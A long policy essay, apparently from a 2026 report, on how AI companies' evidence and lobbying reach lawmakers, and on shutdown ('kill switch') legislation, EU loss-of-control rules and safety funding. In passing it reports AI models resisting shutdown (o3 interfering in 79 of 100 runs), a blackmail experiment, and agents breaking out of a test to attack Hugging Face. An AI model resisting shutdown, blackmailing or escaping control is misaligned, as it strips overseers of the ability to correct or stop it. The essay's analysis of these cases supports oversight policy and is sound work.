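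A policymaker should also consider how many people could have resigned and did not. Suppose that 3,000 researchers work at the leading companies and that each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaving in alarm in a year with no real danger. There is then a 95 per cent chance that at least one does. At least one resignation would therefore be almost certain whether or not the danger was real, however much the person gives up by leaving. If the danger were real and the individual chance were five in 1,000, she should expect about 15 such departures in a year instead of three. She would learn more from the number of departures, and from what the people who leave can document, than from the fame of any one of them. The more than 140 million views of Coxon's post reflect how much it alarmed people and are not evidence of his knowledge.

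### Predictions that can fail

Making a dated forecast does a company no immediate harm, but the company loses some of its reputation if the forecast fails. The forecast's value as a signal therefore depends on whether others can tell that it failed. A forecast of "powerful AI" by 2027 is a poor signal because a company can argue about the definition afterwards. OpenAI's aim of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is somewhat better, provided that OpenAI says in advance what the system must do and somebody else judges whether it does.

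Anthropic passed a modest test of this sort in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated in a technical document on Claude Opus 5.5 that AI was speeding up its progress at least 1.5 times. METR published its assessment about six weeks later, and its central estimate of 1.9 was consistent with Anthropic's. Ryan Greenblatt, an independent safety researcher who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. The comparison isn't quite fair, because he had less information than Anthropic and made his forecast earlier. Still, Anthropic came closer to METR's estimate than he did, even though it had an interest in sounding impressive and he did not.

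One correct prediction is weak evidence that a company forecasts well, because a company that makes many predictions can remind people only of the ones that came true. A policymaker could ask each company for a short list of predictions for the next six months, with terms defined, and keep the list. She would then have a record of each company's accuracy before most of the laws under discussion could take effect.

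### When the act also serves the company

Critics can find a selfish motive for everything described above. OpenAI's cancelled release may have saved it from lawsuits. Anthropic's prospectus protected it from shareholders. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before alarmed people worried about safety, but it could also have pleased investors two weeks before the share sale.

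A selfish motive makes a signal less informative, but not necessarily worthless. In the earlier example, the costly act raised the policymaker's estimate that progress requires action to 71 per cent, because the company would rarely do it otherwise. If self-interest raises the chance of the company doing it otherwise from 5 to 10 per cent, her estimate should still rise to 56 per cent. If it raises that chance to 33 per cent, the act is no more informative than a free warning. So the critic has to argue that the company would have done the same thing anyway. That argument is convincing for the risk pages of a prospectus, but less so for a long training pause.

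A company's acts can also be stronger evidence together than separately when no single selfish motive explains them all. Fear of lawsuits explains why Anthropic would list every conceivable danger for shareholders, but not why it would let METR look for evidence that a plaintiff could later use. A wish to seem powerful might explain why Anthropic welcomed METR's finding on speed, but it poorly explains why the company accepted a public judgment that its models may have crossed a warning threshold. A critic can still say that Anthropic wanted a reputation for openness and thought it worth the embarrassment. That is plausible, and a company that wants such a reputation has to keep letting evaluators in when their findings are bad for business. Policymakers will learn more about Anthropic's motives from the first report by embedded evaluators that threatens a major release than from any it has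 accepted so far.

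## Whether better information changes what lawmakers do

A legislator can believe everything an AI company tells her and still vote as she would have without it. Researchers who study how information affects lawmakers measure four outcomes: attention, belief, public position and vote. Attention is the easiest to obtain, and may mean only that a legislator opened an email or took a meeting. Belief is what she thinks is true, for example about how soon AI will be able to do AI research unaided. A public position is something she signs or says under her own name.

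Getting a lawmaker to take one step may not lead her to take the next, because each has different consequences for her. Nobody outside her office will know that she opened an email or changed her mind. If she signs a statement, opponents can quote it against her at the next election, but it doesn't commit her to anything, and she can sign as many as she likes. A vote forces her to choose, often under pressure from her party, and many bills die before she can vote on them. She may also skip a step, for instance by signing a statement as a favour to a colleague without believing it.

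Comparing lawmakers who met a lobbyist with those who did not is a poor way to measure whether information changes what lawmakers do, because lobbyists may prefer to visit people who already partly agree with them. A field experiment avoids this problem because researchers choose at random which lawmakers get the information. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar in other respects, so a later difference in their behaviour is probably due to the information.

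### Attention

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) was the largest of these experiments, and it was about AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators. They randomly assigned each office one of six messages, so each message went to about 1,200 offices. Some offices received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, an innocent man arrested because of a facial recognition error. Others received expert information with fact sheets, and a comparison group received only background on the think tank.

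Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if somebody there clicked through to the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended a webinar on AI. Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the comparison emails, and stories by 34 per cent. These increases are relative, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to a comparison email, for example, about 13 would have responded to either of the others. Schiff and Schiff conclude only that stories work as well as expert information, and the gap between 28 and 34 per cent is not evidence that they work better. Messages about ethical harm also did as well as messages about economic competition.

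According to a later summary, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), legislatures with full-time staff and more resources engaged much more, although the others probably need the information more. Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were also more likely to engage.

The results suggest that an AI company may get as many offices to click with one well-told incident as with a technical report. But the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT's release, when legislators presumably received fewer emails about AI. Other kinds of information may also attract more attention than stories. According to PoliSciData's *Why Politicians Click*, Roman Senninger and Henrik Seeberg tested what elected and aspiring politicians choose to read and found that statistics and public opinion drew the most interest. An aide who clicks on a fact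 sheet may also soon forget what it said.

### Belief, and officials who can act alone

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville ran experiments with policymakers, aid practitioners and researchers, many of them at workshops held by development banks. Participants estimated the effect of a development programme, saw the results of an evaluation, then estimated again. They revised their estimates more after good news than bad news, and they paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were.

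If policymakers treat evidence about AI the same way, a promise of economic growth will move them more than an equally well-supported warning. They will also tend to remember METR's central estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, and forget how wide the range around it was. But people judging an aid programme usually hope it works, and it isn't obvious what counts as good news about AI. Representative Crawford and Amodei would probably disagree about whether faster progress is good news.

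The best evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort et al., 2021) describes experiments covering 2,150 municipalities. In the first, mayors and other local officials were willing to pay for the results of policy evaluations, and revised their beliefs after learning them. In the second, the researchers told a random group of mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt such letters.

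That is a large effect on what governments did. But a mayor can send reminder letters without winning a vote, and the letters are cheap, bring in money and face no opposition from a rich industry. A member of Congress who accepts that frontier models need testing before release has none of these advantages. She needs a majority, a budget and an agency able to do the testing. The closest AI equivalent to the Brazilian mayor might be an official who can add a shutdown test to a government purchasing contract on her own authority.

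### Support for a bill

In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) tested whether a briefing changes a legislator's public position. He worked in the lower house of an unnamed Southern state with a staffer from the Veterans' Caucus, a bipartisan group of members. The staffer briefed 76 of the 99 legislators on bills to help veterans. For each legislator, Zelizer drew four of the study's sixteen bills at random. He then compared how often legislators cosponsored the bills they had heard about and the other twelve.

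All 76 legislators agreed to a meeting, and the staffer briefed 74 of them in person within three weeks. The staffer gave them a short report on each bill that set out the current law, the problem, the proposed solution and the cost, and told them that the caucus had endorsed none of the bills.

Legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills that the staffer had explained to them and 8.1 per cent of those he had not, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6). This is a relative increase of more than 60 per cent, but the number of extra cosponsorships was modest. The staffer gave 304 explanations, counting each bill for each legislator separately. They produced about 16 more cosponsorships than the 8.1 per cent rate would have, or roughly one extra for every five meetings.

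It is much less clear whether the briefings changed votes. Only six of the sixteen bills reached the floor, and only one of those drew any opposition. That bill contained a serious drafting error, which its sponsor corrected after the briefings. Of the 55 legislators the staffer had not briefed on the bill, 51 (93 per cent) voted for it, compared with 16 of the 21 who had been briefed. That is a gap of about 17 points, but it depends on three or four people. Zelizer also warns that he singled out this bill afterwards, which makes a chance finding more likely.

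The briefing seems to have reduced support for the flawed bill, so a company that pays for legislators to learn more about AI cannot assume they will then like its proposals more. Zelizer also found that information had the most influence on bills that legislators were already inclined to support. If the same is true of AI policy, a briefing on AI risk would be more likely to win over a member who already distrusts technology companies than one who thinks regulation will give China the lead.

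Zelizer ran further experiments on cue-taking, in which legislators follow colleagues they trust, and concluded in *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (2019) that persuading one legislator can change the minds of several. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* describes related research on committees. When a legislator joined a new committee mid-term, their usual cosponsors began voting with them more often on the committee's subject. If AI policy works like this, a company might change more votes by helping three respected members of Congress understand the technology thoroughly than by sending a fact sheet to all 535.

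Party loyalty can stop better information from changing how lawmakers vote. Early American lawmaking on AI looked bipartisan, and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* uses a survey of 129 state legislators and debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to study whether it would stay that way. If AI safety became associated with one party, members of the other might vote against a safety bill even if they believed the evidence.

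### The same briefing from a lobbyist

Zelizer's staffer was not advocating for anything. A year later, in the same legislature, the staffer shared the work with an outside advocate, himself a disabled veteran, who had once interned there and knew many of the members. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) randomly assigned 29 legislators to the staffer and 24 to the advocate. Both men gave the same information about the same kind of bill in person.

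The staffer's briefings again raised cosponsorship. The raw difference was over 10 percentage points, but by chance the staffer had been assigned two already popular bills unusually often. After correcting for this, Camp and colleagues estimated an effect of 4 points. The advocate's briefings had no detectable effect, although he met with 22 of his 24 legislators.

In three further experiments, Camp and colleagues worked with professional lobbyists for colleges and universities in a Northern state. In the first two, a private college's lobbyist asked roughly 210 legislators to voice support on Twitter for two spending programmes, and also sent a random group of them a page of research. In the third, the president of a trade association wrote to some legislators and not to others. None of the three detectably increased support. Legislators who received the college's research in two successive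 years supported the programmes 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2.4 per cent for those who never received it. In the trade association's experiment, no legislator in either group posted the message.

| Experiment | Who gave the information | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | AI think tank | Clicks and webinar sign-ups | Up 28 per cent with expert information, 34 per cent with stories |
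| Hjort and co-authors | Researchers | Adoption of tax reminder letters | Up 10 percentage points |
| Zelizer | Caucus staffer | Cosponsorship | Up from 8.1 to 13.5 per cent |
| Camp and colleagues | Caucus staffer | Cosponsorship | Up 4 percentage points |
| Camp and colleagues | Three lobbyists | Cosponsorship or tweets | No detectable effect |

Camp and colleagues suggest that nonpartisan staff are more credible than outside advocates. This fits the theory that people discount claims from someone with a stake in the answer, but the direct comparison involves one staffer and one advocate. The staffer had briefed the same chamber the year before, so legislators may have trusted him because his earlier reports had been accurate. Or he may have explained things better.

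The null results from the professional lobbyists are also only weak evidence that lobbying doesn't matter. So few legislators tweeted at all that the study could easily have missed a real effect of one or two points. The lobbyists approached legislators when the content of the bills was largely settled, whereas an influential company might lobby months earlier, during drafting. And the college lobbyist kept a few party leaders, the people he considered most important, out of the experiment because he was unwilling to leave them unlobbied.

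Where lobbying takes place may matter as well. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Christian Grose and others in which lobbying a legislator's staff raised the legislator's public support by 12 points when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner, but had no such effect when the lobbyist made the same case in the capitol building. If that result is reliable, it supports Sarah West's suspicion that Altman's private dinner helped win him a warm reception in Congress, and a technically accurate briefing in an office might have done less for him.

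### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

None of these experiments tested whether warnings about advanced AI lead legislators to take a public position. The closest record comes from ControlAI, which briefs British parliamentarians on the risk that AI more capable than humans could cause human extinction. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports 140 introductory meetings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 with parliamentarians themselves and 14 with only their staff.

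At the meetings, ControlAI asks each parliamentarian to support a short statement. The statement cites warnings about extinction from Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company chief executives, describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Staffers and MPs told ControlAI at the start that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but by February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. The statement is easier to sign because it calls on the government to keep a promise it had already made, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing her party's stated policy.

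García Martínez says that the first ten supporters were the hardest to find. After 40 or 50, existing supporters began to introduce their colleagues, and each new signature took less work. This is what cue-taking would predict. Late signatures are therefore weaker evidence than early ones that the briefing was persuasive, because late signers could also follow the example of dozens of colleagues.

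Estimates of ControlAI's success rate vary by source and date. In May 2025, García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers she had met supported the campaign. A year later, lgonza and a co-author put the rate at about 48.5 per cent in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Their figure covers only politicians who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI, and it excludes anyone who signed without a meeting.

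The increase between the two percentages doesn't show that the briefings became 50% more persuasive. A parliamentarian who heard the case in April 2025 and signed in October counted as a failure when García Martínez wrote and as a success when lgonza did. Later signatories could also see that colleagues had signed. If each percentage is right for the meetings held by then, about 70 in the first case and 160 in the second, ControlAI would have won 23 signatures from the first 70 meetings and 78 from all 160. The additional 55 would have come from the later 90 meetings and from people briefed earlier who decided late. The two percentages don't show how many of those 55 signed because of what they heard in a briefing.

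The total of 125 parliamentarians who had signed by 5 May 2026 is even harder to interpret. Dividing it by 160 meetings gives 78 per cent, but that figure includes people who signed without attending a meeting. Again assuming a base of 160 politicians, about 47 of the 125 did so. ControlAI attributes only 5 to 10 signatures to emails from constituents. Most of the other 40 or so may have followed a colleague, replied to an approach by email, or reacted to the news.

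Both percentages also rest on ControlAI's own records. lgonza and the co-author disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and that they let ControlAI comment on their draft. The signatures are public, so a journalist can check the numerator by asking the 125 signatories, but only ControlAI knows how many people it approached.

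A larger difficulty is the lack of a control group. The people who accepted a meeting may have been more inclined to worry about AI than those who ignored the invitation. García Martínez herself says that sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development also drew parliamentarians to the subject during those months. Some might have signed a similar statement from anybody. With roughly three people briefing parliamentarians, ControlAI could not meet everyone at once, so it could have invited them in random order and compared those invited in the first six months with those still waiting. Even then, the comparison would understate the briefings' effect if early signers recruited colleagues on the waiting list.

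lgonza and the co-author compared the campaign with eight others and judged its recruitment among the fastest for its size. One of the eight shows how far signatures are from a law, and how a campaign can cover the distance. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, launched in May 2005, collected the signatures of 412 MPs, 64 per cent of the House of Commons, in favour of binding climate targets. It also had about 200,000 people writing to their MPs and a coalition of more than 100 organisations. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in 2008. ControlAI's 125 signatories include 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, or about 7 per cent of the Commons.

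Some of them have done more than sign. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment to a government cyber security bill, backed by 11 MPs from three parties. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. When lgonza wrote in May, the Commons had not yet considered it. The amendment is the strongest sign that the briefings affected what parliamentarians do, because ControlAI helped write it. But an amendment with 11 backers can fail without getting the government's attention.

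### A company as the messenger

ControlAI's briefers rely heavily on the AI companies' own warnings. García Martínez shows parliamentarians a one-sentence statement from 2023 that says AI could cause extinction, and points out Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories, beside scientists such as Hinton and Bengio. She advises against making the claim without this support, because a parliamentarian will ask why he should believe a stranger. In her experience, the mood changes once he sees that the people building the technology have signed.

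Some parliamentarians reply that the executives are hyping AI to attract investment. The briefer calls this a fair concern, but answers that scientists with less to gain have given the same warning and that some employees gave up valuable shares to speak out. Citing executives helps her start the conversation, but she needs to cite other people to answer this objection. An executive giving the briefing could cite the same scientists, but would find the objection more awkward to answer.

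No one has tested how much the executives' names affect whether lawmakers sign. ControlAI could show half of its new contacts the full list of signatories and the other half only the scientists, then compare how many in each half sign. If the names of Altman and Amodei raised the rate, companies would already be influencing lawmakers through people they do not employ. Campaigners would do better to leave the names out if they lowered the rate.

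Companies have far better access than ControlAI. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Ministers at the department responsible for technology met Google and its DeepMind subsidiary 37 times, and people from outside the industry a total of 28 times. These counts somewhat understate ControlAI's access, because it chose to concentrate on ordinary members of Parliament, whose meetings are not on record.

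Ministers can do more with what they learn than backbenchers can. A British minister with a majority behind her has power closer to the Brazilian mayor's than a member of Congress does, although she still needs her colleagues' agreement for a new law. One department had 314 AI meetings in 15 months, which should have been enough if ministers lacked only information. What they heard in those meetings matters more, and if companies talk to ministers as they do to parliamentarians, ministers heard mostly about AI's benefits.

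Taken literally, Camp and colleagues' results suggest that a company should give its evidence to people like the caucus staffer and let them explain it to legislators. Legislative research services and the AI Security Institute could do this. The company would lose control of the message, as the sponsor of the flawed veterans' bill did when the staffer's briefings appeared to turn legislators against the bill. A neutral expert who explains why frontier models need testing may also explain what is wrong with the company's preferred test.

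### Evidence sent to regulators

Agencies often have to decide technical questions that legislators leave open, and American law usually requires them to invite public comments before issuing a rule. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used these comments to examine who supplies evidence. After removing very short comments and mass mailings, they had 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

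Businesses cited less than any other kind of organisation, although the researchers had expected that businesses might swamp regulators with technical material, a tactic known as information capture. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many at the same length, and trade associations about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mainly on websites.

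Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. Across all groups, 38 commenters accounted for 55 per cent of the self-citations. Of the businesses' self-citations, 64 per cent were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. AI research moves quickly, so this may only mean that the work was new.

Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen a regulator's options, and businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow them. Their citation counts do not fully support this description, because a campaign group can cite ten papers that all favour its own proposal, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record which options a comment endorsed. Their business category also covers every firm that commented on AI, from frontier developers to companies that only use the technology. A comment can also contain valuable evidence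 without citing anything. If Anthropic told an agency how often its AI agents had ignored instructions, Tran and colleagues would not have counted that information unless the company cited a source, even though no university could have supplied it.

The study also did not measure whether the evidence affected any rule. Tran and colleagues mention a survey in which former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations, but officials may not act on the comments they value. Alexander Love analyzed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it changed nothing in the binding text. According to Love, agencies cite comments partly to protect their rules in court, and they often cite well-resourced groups whose advice they have rejected. An AI company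 that is cited throughout the explanation of a new rule can therefore tell that officials read its comment, but it would have to compare the draft with the final text to learn whether they took its advice.

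## What controllability research gives policymakers, and who pays for it

An official needs to know what AI companies are able to do before she can write a workable rule, even though she can ignore their comments on a draft. For example, before requiring every company to be able to stop its models within a minute, she has to find out whether that is possible and how an inspector would check it. Research on controllability can answer both questions.

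Research can lead to rules in three ways. It can show that companies can meet a requirement, which weakens the objection that a law would shut down an industry. It can give inspectors a test, so that a law can require companies to achieve a result rather than just promise it. And it can reveal a failure that few people knew about, which gives legislators a reason to write a rule.

In May 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, reported that in a small experiment OpenAI's o3 model interfered with its own shutdown in 79 of 100 test runs. When the researchers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. That failure deserved legislators' attention, and inspectors could run the same test on later models. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI obeyed the explicit instruction every time, so a requirement to obey it could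 be met, at least in that test. Results like this do reach Congress. Neal Dunn, for example, referred to the Claude blackmail experiment.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

People who hope that research will make AI rules easier to pass often cite the history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, disputed the science but promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health.

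DuPont's chemists looked for substitutes for CFCs in the 1970s and found several that might work, but they cost more and needed years of safety testing. The company wound down most of the search around 1980, when further American regulation began to look unlikely. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The next year DuPont said that substitutes could reach the market in about five years if policy made them worth producing, and it publicly backed an international limit on CFCs.

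In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont still resisted going further, and in early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after an international scientific panel had found ozone loss well beyond Antarctica, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely.

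Scholars disagree about whether substitutes for CFCs led to the treaty or resulted from it. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont backed regulation because it expected to profit. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins, and a ban would create a market for more expensive chemicals that DuPont was better placed than its rivals to supply. Parson (2003), in *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, puts more weight on what happened after governments agreed to act. In his account, the treaty's expert panels brought together engineers from the industries that used CFCs, who found ways to cut CFC use much faster than anyone had predicted. Some of the best solutions involved no new chemical. Electronics firms, for example, learned to clean circuit boards with water or to make boards that didn't need cleaning.

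The pause around 1980 supports Parson's account, because DuPont already had promising compounds but did little with them until a rule looked likely again. Maxwell and Briscoe better explain why DuPont supported regulation after fighting it for a decade. Together, the two accounts suggest that early research reduced DuPont's opposition, while the prospect of a rule persuaded companies to pay for the rest of the work. If AI is similar, an AI company that funds controllability research when no rule is likely may stop when it needs the money elsewhere.

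In some ways, the comparison makes the AI case look better than it is. Inspectors could measure how many tonnes of CFCs a factory produced, but they have no such measure of how controllable an AI system is. DuPont could also sell a replacement for CFCs. AI companies can sell controllability up to a point, since few customers want an agent that ignores its limits, but customers have little reason to pay extra to prevent a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. The scientists who found the ozone hole also worked for a public body, the British Antarctic Survey, rather than a company that sold CFCs.

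### The shutdown bill in Congress

On 23 July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would make one part of controllability a legal requirement. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Lieu's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

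The text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is a little weaker. It would require the Department of Homeland Security to write a rule within 90 days of enactment that makes companies keep the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the model down. The department would only have to *consider* requiring throttling (slowing a model or giving it less computing power), disabling single capabilities, and moving customers to an older version.

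Companies would also have to report "covered incidents" within 15 days. These would include a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or gaining access to its own weights without permission. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage would also count. After such an incident, the department could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime.

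Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out any order itself and that officials would get no direct access to its servers. Once a company confirms that it has carried out an emergency order, the department must verify compliance, for example by audit or on-site inspection. Before that, officials could issue subpoenas and open investigations, but the bill schedules no routine test of whether the kill switch works. Officials might therefore discover during an emergency that it doesn't work.

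The timetable shows how much the bill depends on unfinished research. The binding rule is due after 90 days, while the department has 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a model down. Companies could therefore have to keep a working switch for three months before the government had defined one. Information that companies submit would also be exempt from freedom of information laws, so outside researchers could not easily check the result.

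The bill would fine a company up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Anthropic's reported revenue rate of $65 billion a year is about $178 million a day, so the maximum fines would be about 1 per cent and 11 per cent of its daily revenue.

The bill would cover an AI system only if it took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at current cloud prices, and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the bill would exclude a model released this year, because it earned nothing last year. The department could fix that in the annual update of definitions that the bill requires, and it would need to revise the cost threshold too. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) reported that AI chips were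 becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective each year and training methods 2.5 times more efficient. If both trends continued, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $29 million after one year and about $8 million after two.

The switch would also not work on a stolen copy, although a model gaining access to its own weights would trigger a report and perhaps an order.

### Whether the bill would have covered Hugging Face

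Lieu and Moran's draft of the AI Kill Switch Act is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) relays concerns that the bill was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident", but the sponsors had already written it when they used the attack to promote it. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that their announcement cited the attack as an example of the danger. The attack therefore cannot explain why they wanted a rule, although it may explain why more people paid attention to theirs.

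The bill probably would not have applied to the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", whereas the attack began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents broke out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. It would be harder to argue that an unreleased model met the bill's requirement that the company offer the system to outsiders.

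The exemption for tests has a sensible purpose, since a company that had to report every bad result to Homeland Security might test less. But most evidence about shutdown failures comes from tests. If a company repeated Palisade's experiment in its own laboratory and a model resisted shutdown, the bill would not require it to tell anyone.

In December 2026 the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January, after which he would have to introduce the bill again. His chances of a vote next year have improved. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post in November and that Moran became a co-chair of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. Democrats, who take control of both houses in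 January, argue that the rapid growth of AI demands action (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms*, 2026). A law would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan support for mandatory kill switches but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

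Senators briefly debated the idea in September, when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, which would also leave the switch with the companies. A single objection blocks such a request. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He wanted a committee to study the subject first. Research could answer Paul's question by establishing which systems are dangerous enough to need a switch, but Kennedy rejected the committee because he thought another study would only cause delay.

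### Europe's loss-of-control duties

The European Union's AI Act already requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. It lists four risks that companies must always consider, including loss of control, which it defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

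A company that signs the code's safety chapter must write down how it will judge whether the risk is acceptable. It must then test its models, reduce the risk where necessary, and send a report to the Commission's AI Office when it puts a model on the market. It must also report serious incidents, and has five days to do so if a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems. The code lets the company choose its safeguards and has no equivalent of the list of shutdown abilities in Lieu's bill.

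Europe has stronger verification rules on paper. The code generally requires independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and the AI Act lets the AI Office demand documents and test a model itself. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The weakness is that evaluators apply a threshold for acceptable risk that each company proposes for itself, so two companies could pass with very different models. Regulators could set a common threshold only if researchers could measure loss-of-control risk in a way that worked for every model.

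OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act's duties still apply to it.

| | AI Kill Switch Act (United States) | AI Act and Code of Practice (European Union) |
|---|---|---|
| What companies must do | Keep the ability to stop, restrict and shut down large commercial models, and report incidents within 15 days | Assess loss-of-control risk, reduce it to a level the company has justified, and report to the AI Office |
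| Who can check | Homeland Security, with a compulsory audit only after an emergency order | Outside evaluators in most cases, and the AI Office |
| Position in December 2026 | In committee, expires on 3 January 2027 unless passed | Duties in force since August 2025, powers to enforce them since August 2026 |

### The money

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The version they first circulated in October 2023 asked for the same share. They described a third as comparable to spending on AI capabilities, but a company that spent a third on safety and the rest on capabilities would be spending twice as much on capabilities.

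The target also covers much more than control. It includes research on overseeing models, understanding their inner workings, reducing bias and defending against influence operations, so a company could meet it without spending anything on shutdown. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether a company had met it. Anthropic's draft prospectus, for example, gave no figure for safety spending. Some work also makes a model both safer and easier to sell, such as training it to follow instructions more faithfully, and the company decides which budget pays for it.

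OpenAI made the most specific promise of any company, and did not keep it. In July 2023 it created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised the team, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date". In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that OpenAI had never provided the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

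Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the amount it set aside would have become a smaller share of its computing capacity each year, because the promise covered only a percentage of what the company had in 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units of capacity that summer and doubled it every year, the 20 units promised would be 20 per cent of the total in the first year, 10 per cent in the second, 5 per cent in the third and 2.5 per cent in the fourth. A policymaker who hears a similar pledge could ask what it is a percentage of and who will publish the accounts.

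Companies have also paid into shared funds. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founders of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, joined several philanthropists in starting an AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. By February 2026 the British government put the total at £27 million, about a fifth of it (£5.6 million) from OpenAI.

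These sums are useful to university researchers but tiny for the industry. The big technology companies expected to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, or about $74 million an hour, so the whole Alignment Project costs as much as half an hour of that spending. This comparison doesn't cover all safety spending, since companies also employ their own safety researchers and may spend far more on them than they give away. Outsiders can see what the companies give to outside researchers, but they can't add up the internal spending because the companies don't publish it.

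### When the industry pays for the evidence

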